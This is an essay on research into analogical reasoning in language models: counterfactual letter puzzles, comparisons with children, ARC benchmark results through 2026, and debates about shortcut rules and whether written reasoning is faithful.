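Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in the digit matrices. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81 per cent right and people got 72 per cent. When they moved the blank to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent and people scored 77 per cent. A blank at the end may be easier for a language model because it only has to continue the text. But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, so it did not always depend on familiar material.

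On the stories, GPT-4's accuracy depended on the order of the answers. It chose correctly all 18 times when the right story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in either order. With only 18 stories, this is weaker evidence than the results on letters and digits.

### The dispute over counting

Two earlier papers, one by Lewis and Mitchell and one by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, had reported that altered alphabets lowered the models' scores. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these puzzles require working out each letter's position in the altered alphabet. Language models count badly, so they might fail the puzzles even if they can reason by analogy.

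To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. In the example above, the code would number the letters, turning bfzt into 6, 7, 8, 9 and bfzn into 6, 7, 8, 10. It would then number pdic as 21, 22, 23, 24, make the same change to get 21, 22, 23, 25, and turn the result back into letters, pdis. This version solved 40 of 60 such puzzles, and 30 of 60 harder ones that involved steps of two letters instead of one. People did about equally well, and GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

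The model numbered the letters without being told to, and whenever it answered correctly, it also explained the rule correctly. It did just as well with a newly invented alphabet, so it had not memorised the answers. Many of its mistakes were reasonable. It got all 20 puzzles about repairing a sequence wrong, but in 16 of them it followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles do not require counting, because a solver only has to see that n follows t and s follows c. They seem right, and GPT-4 could find the next letter without code. Counting also does not obviously explain why moving the blank in a matrix causes so much trouble.

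The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in more than the use of code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 had no usable concept of a successor. It could find and explain the rule in an alphabet it had never seen, though it needed more help than a person does.

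### Children and newer models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four later models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Mitchell was one of the researchers. Everyone solved five easy letter-string puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then the equivalent puzzles in Greek letters and in an invented list of symbols. These are the percentages they got right:

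| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o easily beat the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but lost to them on puzzles with symbols. All four models sometimes copied a letter literally, which none of the people did. For example, when ab changed to ac, the models sometimes changed gh to gc instead of gi.

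Stevenson and colleagues then tested separate parts of the task. The models could still repeat a symbol, which does not depend on the order of the list, but they had more trouble moving back one place or forward two. Claude 3.5 did well when asked directly for a symbol's neighbours, even though its analogy score fell. Lewis and Mitchell had found much the same with GPT-4.

The models had some advantages, including a solved example that the people did not get. They also had a large handicap, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to write out the steps. The limit suits a comparison with children who type only an answer, but it doesn't show what a model can do when it can work through a problem. Within each family, larger models generally did better, with a marked improvement on symbols, so the failure looks more like a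 matter of degree than a fixed limit of language models.

Mitchell's website dates the journal version of the study to 2026, but the models in the table are from 2024. None is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained further to write out intermediate text before it answers. Lewis and Mitchell also left such models for later work. Newer models routinely write out the kind of working that accompanied GPT-4's success with code, so these scores don't reliably predict how newer models would do on the same puzzles. Researchers have tested newer models much more on ARC's coloured grids than on these puzzles.

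### From letters to bridges

Letter-string puzzles are a poor test of whether a network can extend the concept of a bridge to "bridging the gender gap." Webb and colleagues' 2022 study comes closer to testing this, because it also gave GPT-3 problems that require applying an idea from one real situation to another.

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but any ray strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. They then gave it a story about a general who cannot send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, and so sends small groups along several roads. With this story in the prompt, GPT-3 proposed aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. It also matched the army to the rays and the dictator in the fortress to the tumour. When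 they added two irrelevant stories, it failed to make the connection, as people often do, until they told it to consider the earlier text.

An army and a beam of radiation have little in common on the surface, so this looks like the kind of abstraction Mitchell described. But the tumour problem is a classic in psychology, so GPT-3's training data may well have included it. Webb and colleagues got similar results with other stories that lead to the same solution, which makes simple recall of the fortress story less likely.

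GPT-3 did much worse on a problem designed for children, which was to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using things such as a walking cane, a cardboard tube and a sheet of posterboard. It was first given a story about a genie who had to move jewels between two bottles. It could match parts of the story to parts of the problem, but most of its plans were elaborate and made no physical sense. The task resembles Mitchell's example of using a leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table, which also requires knowing what an object can do. The result supports her suspicion that fluent use of a word can hide a gap in understanding.

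If Mitchell's "never" applies to language models, the fortress result makes it look too strong. The gumball result shows that GPT-3 grasped such things far less well than a child does. Neither result directly tests her bridge claim, which was about networks that learn from pictures.

### Transfer after training on everything

Mitchell also worried about transfer, which means using what one has learned in one area to do better in another. In April 2021 she told Quanta Magazine's podcast that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion game-playing programs, could not apply their skill to anything else. A person who has learned checkers may find chess easier to learn, and may use ideas from chess elsewhere in life.

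Steven Strogatz, the podcast's host, reminded her of this in July 2026 and asked whether it was still true. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she had been describing systems built for particular games. Large language models "are trained on everything", she said, so in some sense they do not have to transfer anything. She said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in these models, especially in mathematics, where so much of what people know is available as text or video. She also said she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI as far as it had.

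This is a fair point, but it also complicates Mitchell's own position. If nobody can tell what is new to a model, its successes cannot prove that it transferred anything, and its failures are hard to interpret. Invented alphabets are one way around this, and unsolved mathematical problems are another, since a model may have read all the ideas a solution needs but cannot have read the solution.

Strogatz raised the example of an AI model that had recently solved the unit distance problem, one of the many questions left by Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had not really tried. Mitchell said she considered it creative to bring two unexpected things together and get something that works. It reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones.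 She did not know how many wrong paths the new model had taken, or how it had recognised the right one.

She also wondered whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields. She pointed out that the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov did not necessarily lead anywhere outside chess. Many questions in science, even in physics, are less well formulated than a theorem and have no proof to aim for. In November 2026, four months after these remarks, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP the same month. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s.

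## The ARC grid puzzles, from unsolved in 2021 to nearly solved in 2026

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new skill from very little experience. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver infers from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies to a new grid. Chollet released 800 of the 1,000 puzzles and kept the rest hidden for testing.

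Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on core knowledge. A solver may need to see a patch of colour as an object, count objects, or notice that one lies inside another, but doesn't need to know any facts about the world. Chollet argued that this makes it fair to compare people with machines.

One of the smallest public puzzles has three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row. The made-up grids below follow its rule. The word after each arrow is the colour the whole row turns.

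| Row | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | black black grey → green | grey black black → red | black black grey → ? |
| Middle | black grey black → yellow | black grey black → yellow | grey black black → ? |
| Bottom | grey black black → red | grey black black → red | black grey black → ? |

The answer is green, red, yellow. Rows correspond when their grey cells are in the same position: left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green. Matching top row with top row doesn't work, because the top row turns green in one example and red in the other.

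Mitchell told Pavlus that ARC was an analogy challenge. In this puzzle, for example, the solver has to work out which parts of one grid correspond to which parts of another, then apply that correspondence to a new case. ARC also required few-shot learning and core knowledge, and she called it something of a holy grail.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The first ARC contest ran on the competition site Kaggle in 2020. The winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, without a neural network.

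Many ARC puzzles are hard even for people, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell wrote 480 easier ones for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91 per cent of them. The Kaggle winner, a hand-built search program, solved 52 per cent, and GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 25 per cent.

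That changed in 2024, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. A new contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85 per cent. The best entry reached about 54 per cent, using a language model that trained further on each new puzzle's examples before answering. That December, Chollet and colleagues tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 other hidden puzzles. It scored 76 per cent at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort. People average 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

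OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, which had the same format as the hidden ones. Mitchell had objected to this kind of training in 2021. But the hidden puzzles used different rules, which o3 still had to infer from a few examples.

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, no longer distinguishes between the best models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, lists ten models at exactly 98.5 per cent in its *Results*. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles in the same format, and the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of them. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams also passed 85 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

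ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. These are recent scores for three leading models, in per cent:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
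| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The set-up is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The alternative also keeps the model's private reasoning. ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to play using the standard set-up, which also makes it easier to compare different companies' models. But the alternative seems a fairer comparison with people, because they remember what they were thinking a move ago.

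GPT-5.6 scored under 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the alternative, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, and in the alternative set-up Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people, even once they could win.

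Mitchell complained about systems that need thousands of examples. Astra's original training was vast, but it then learned the rules of an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people needed. ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. It plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, which will measure whether systems can come up with new ideas.

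### Whether models find the intended rule

A right answer on ARC does not reveal how a model got it. After o3's success, Mitchell and her colleagues examined whether such models use the ideas that the puzzles' designers had in mind or rely on shortcuts. They first released the study as *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?*

Beger and colleagues gave the ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each for a grid and a rule in plain English. In the usual text version of ARC, each colour is an arbitrary number. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test.

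A shortcut sometimes also gives the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the rarest colours, put their numbers in order and took the second, which happened to be correct.

The researchers classified the rules by hand. These are the percentages when the models could run Python code:

| | Right grids, from text | Right answers from text that had an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
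| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

People, who worked from images, got 73 per cent of the grids right on their first attempt. The earlier figure of 91 per cent allowed up to three attempts. For about 7 per cent of their right answers, people gave an unintended or wrong rule. They mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models, which tended to write about cells, rows and numbers.

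The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with their right answers. In the unlikely case that all of these were shortcuts, the human share of shortcuts would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they could not have used them. Beger and colleagues reply that others had cited scores on this text version as proof of humanlike abstraction, so it was the right version to check.

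When the models received the puzzles as text, their accuracy overstated how often they had grasped the intended idea, although o3 did state that idea for most of the puzzles it solved. With images, the models often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, partly because they had trouble seeing how big the grid was, so accuracy understated what they had grasped.

### PotARCin and five uses of a rule

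A person who understands a rule can usually do more than apply it once. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) therefore tested five other uses of each ARC rule. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for correct answers that hide a misunderstanding.

In the grey-cell puzzle, a model would have to write a program that recolours any such grid, judge whether each of five finished pairs follows the rule, invent a new pair, and repair a faulty one. It would also have to work backwards from the final colours to the positions of the grey cells. For example, if the rows ended up red, red and green, the grey cells must have been on the left, left and right.

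The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own. The middle column of this table gives the score a model would get on all five uses if its failures on each were unrelated:

| Model | Ordinary answer | All five uses | All five, if failures were unrelated | New puzzles, ordinary answer | New puzzles, all five uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
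| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 40 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 30 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses. A model that passed each use 85 per cent of the time, with unrelated failures, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. But if a model either had a rule or lacked it, it would tend to pass or fail all five together. GPT-5.4 scored about 74 per cent on the old puzzles for the hardest use, writing the program, so it would then have passed all five on about 74 per cent of them, but it did so on only 47 per cent.

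To see whether the variety of uses mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. When asked for five different uses of a rule, the model failed at least once 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent when asked for the same use five times. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from the model being erratic, rather than from it being able to use a rule in one way but not another.

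Beger and colleagues place more weight on the models' contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but got another use of the rule wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time on the old puzzles. A low figure is almost inevitable, because a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers. The frequency of the mistakes is more informative. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged fewer than 3 per cent of the finished pairs, but failed to invent a valid new pair about 18 per cent of the time.

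The very low scores on the new puzzles are harder to interpret. The models ran at low reasoning effort, though Claude had a large allowance for thinking. When the researchers removed that allowance, Claude's score for all five uses on the old puzzles fell from 38 to 22 per cent, so more effort might have helped the other models. The researchers also did not formally compare the models with people. Colleagues of each puzzle's author tried the ordinary version, and the puzzle was kept if at least one of them solved it. Nobody measured how many people could pass all five uses, and many people cannot write a program.

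Newer models would probably do better. The researchers guess that their puzzles fall between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and the best models now score above 90 per cent on both. PotARCin also does not test conceptual slippage, which was central to Copycat. Its new examples all stay close to the originals, so a model never has to stretch a rule to fit a different kind of situation.

### Combining language models with other methods

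Mitchell told Pavlus in 2021 that researchers would have to combine the existing approaches to AI. Some of the progress on ARC came from such combinations. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops" as the main theme of 2025. In one common kind, a system writes a program to solve a puzzle, uses feedback to find the errors, and tries again.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well search could do without a neural network. Their program, which looks for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples, solved 13 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a tiny cost. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent. The combined system scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, although that score and the 24 per cent may not come from the same hidden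 puzzles.

Jens Lehmann and colleagues built Tycho for ARC-AGI-3. Its language model can request a working simulation of the game, test it and plan with it. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus offers mathematicians a similar division of labour. The system can tolerate bad guesses from its language model because Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, rejects them.

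But the strongest models need such help less and less. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without relying on a separate search program. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model had solved the unit distance problem by reasoning alone, adding that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean."

When ARC Prize did let Astra run code, Astra built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. Even without code, it invented a compact notation for objects and plans. Mitchell had expected researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Astra did some of this itself, so it is hard to classify as one approach or several.

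### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In his July 2026 essay, Pavlus asked Mitchell what researchers know about AI reasoning. She told Quanta Magazine that writing out intermediate text improves a model's answers. But the text need not reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it can be removed.

Several experiments support her. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace written reasoning. A third team found that 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps in some openly available models had very little effect on their answers to maths questions.

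Kambhampati suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, so its meaning hardly matters as long as it brings up something useful. This would also explain why models have improved so much in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and developers can reward a model for steps that lead to correct answers.

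Bubeck dismissed the critical research, in particular a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. He said the failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may be right, and the researchers Pavlus interviewed accepted that results from small open models may not apply to the best ones. But outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI does not publish its models' raw reasoning. For the unit distance proof, it released a rewritten summary of the reasoning.

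The experiments show that the written text can be a poor record of how a model works, but they do not rule out reasoning inside it. They also barely weaken the shortcut study, which used rules that the models gave as part of their answers. Beger and colleagues found that these rules matched the accompanying grids in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unreliable text by studying how models represent puzzles internally. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, they generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, clustered even when their rules differed considerably. They clustered much less by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". So the models had formed abstractions, though not mainly the ones the designers used to organise the puzzles.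 This doesn't settle the argument with Kambhampati, because a system that retrieves similar material would also need to represent similar puzzles in similar ways.

Mondorf and colleagues also gave each puzzle ten test grids. The best of the openly available models they tried got 63 per cent of the grids right, but it solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. "Same and different", which had been difficult for image-recognition networks in 2021, was still among the hardest concepts, with a best score of 44 per cent.

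Pavlus finds Kambhampati's account plausible but does not consider the question settled. He compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", a word that usefully describes an engine's output without implying that there are horses inside. He also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers fool themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND".

Mitchell herself said it depends whether the reasons matter. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, is useful even though nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. But she said people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a system, including when nobody can easily check its work.

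In March 2026, she told Riley that dealing with novelty requires world models, meaning internal models of how things work, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think large language models had that capacity yet. She also doubted that individual people's intelligence is as general as it seems, and attributed much of its generality to their living among others.

Astra's results came six months later and count against the first of these views. To win an unfamiliar game, Astra had to work out how the game behaved and use this to plan. Its notes recorded objects, rules and the effects of actions. ARC Prize describes this as building a causal model of a world. But the games' worlds are small and have fixed rules, so success in them is weaker evidence about the open-ended situations, such as driving, that Mitchell had in mind in 2021.
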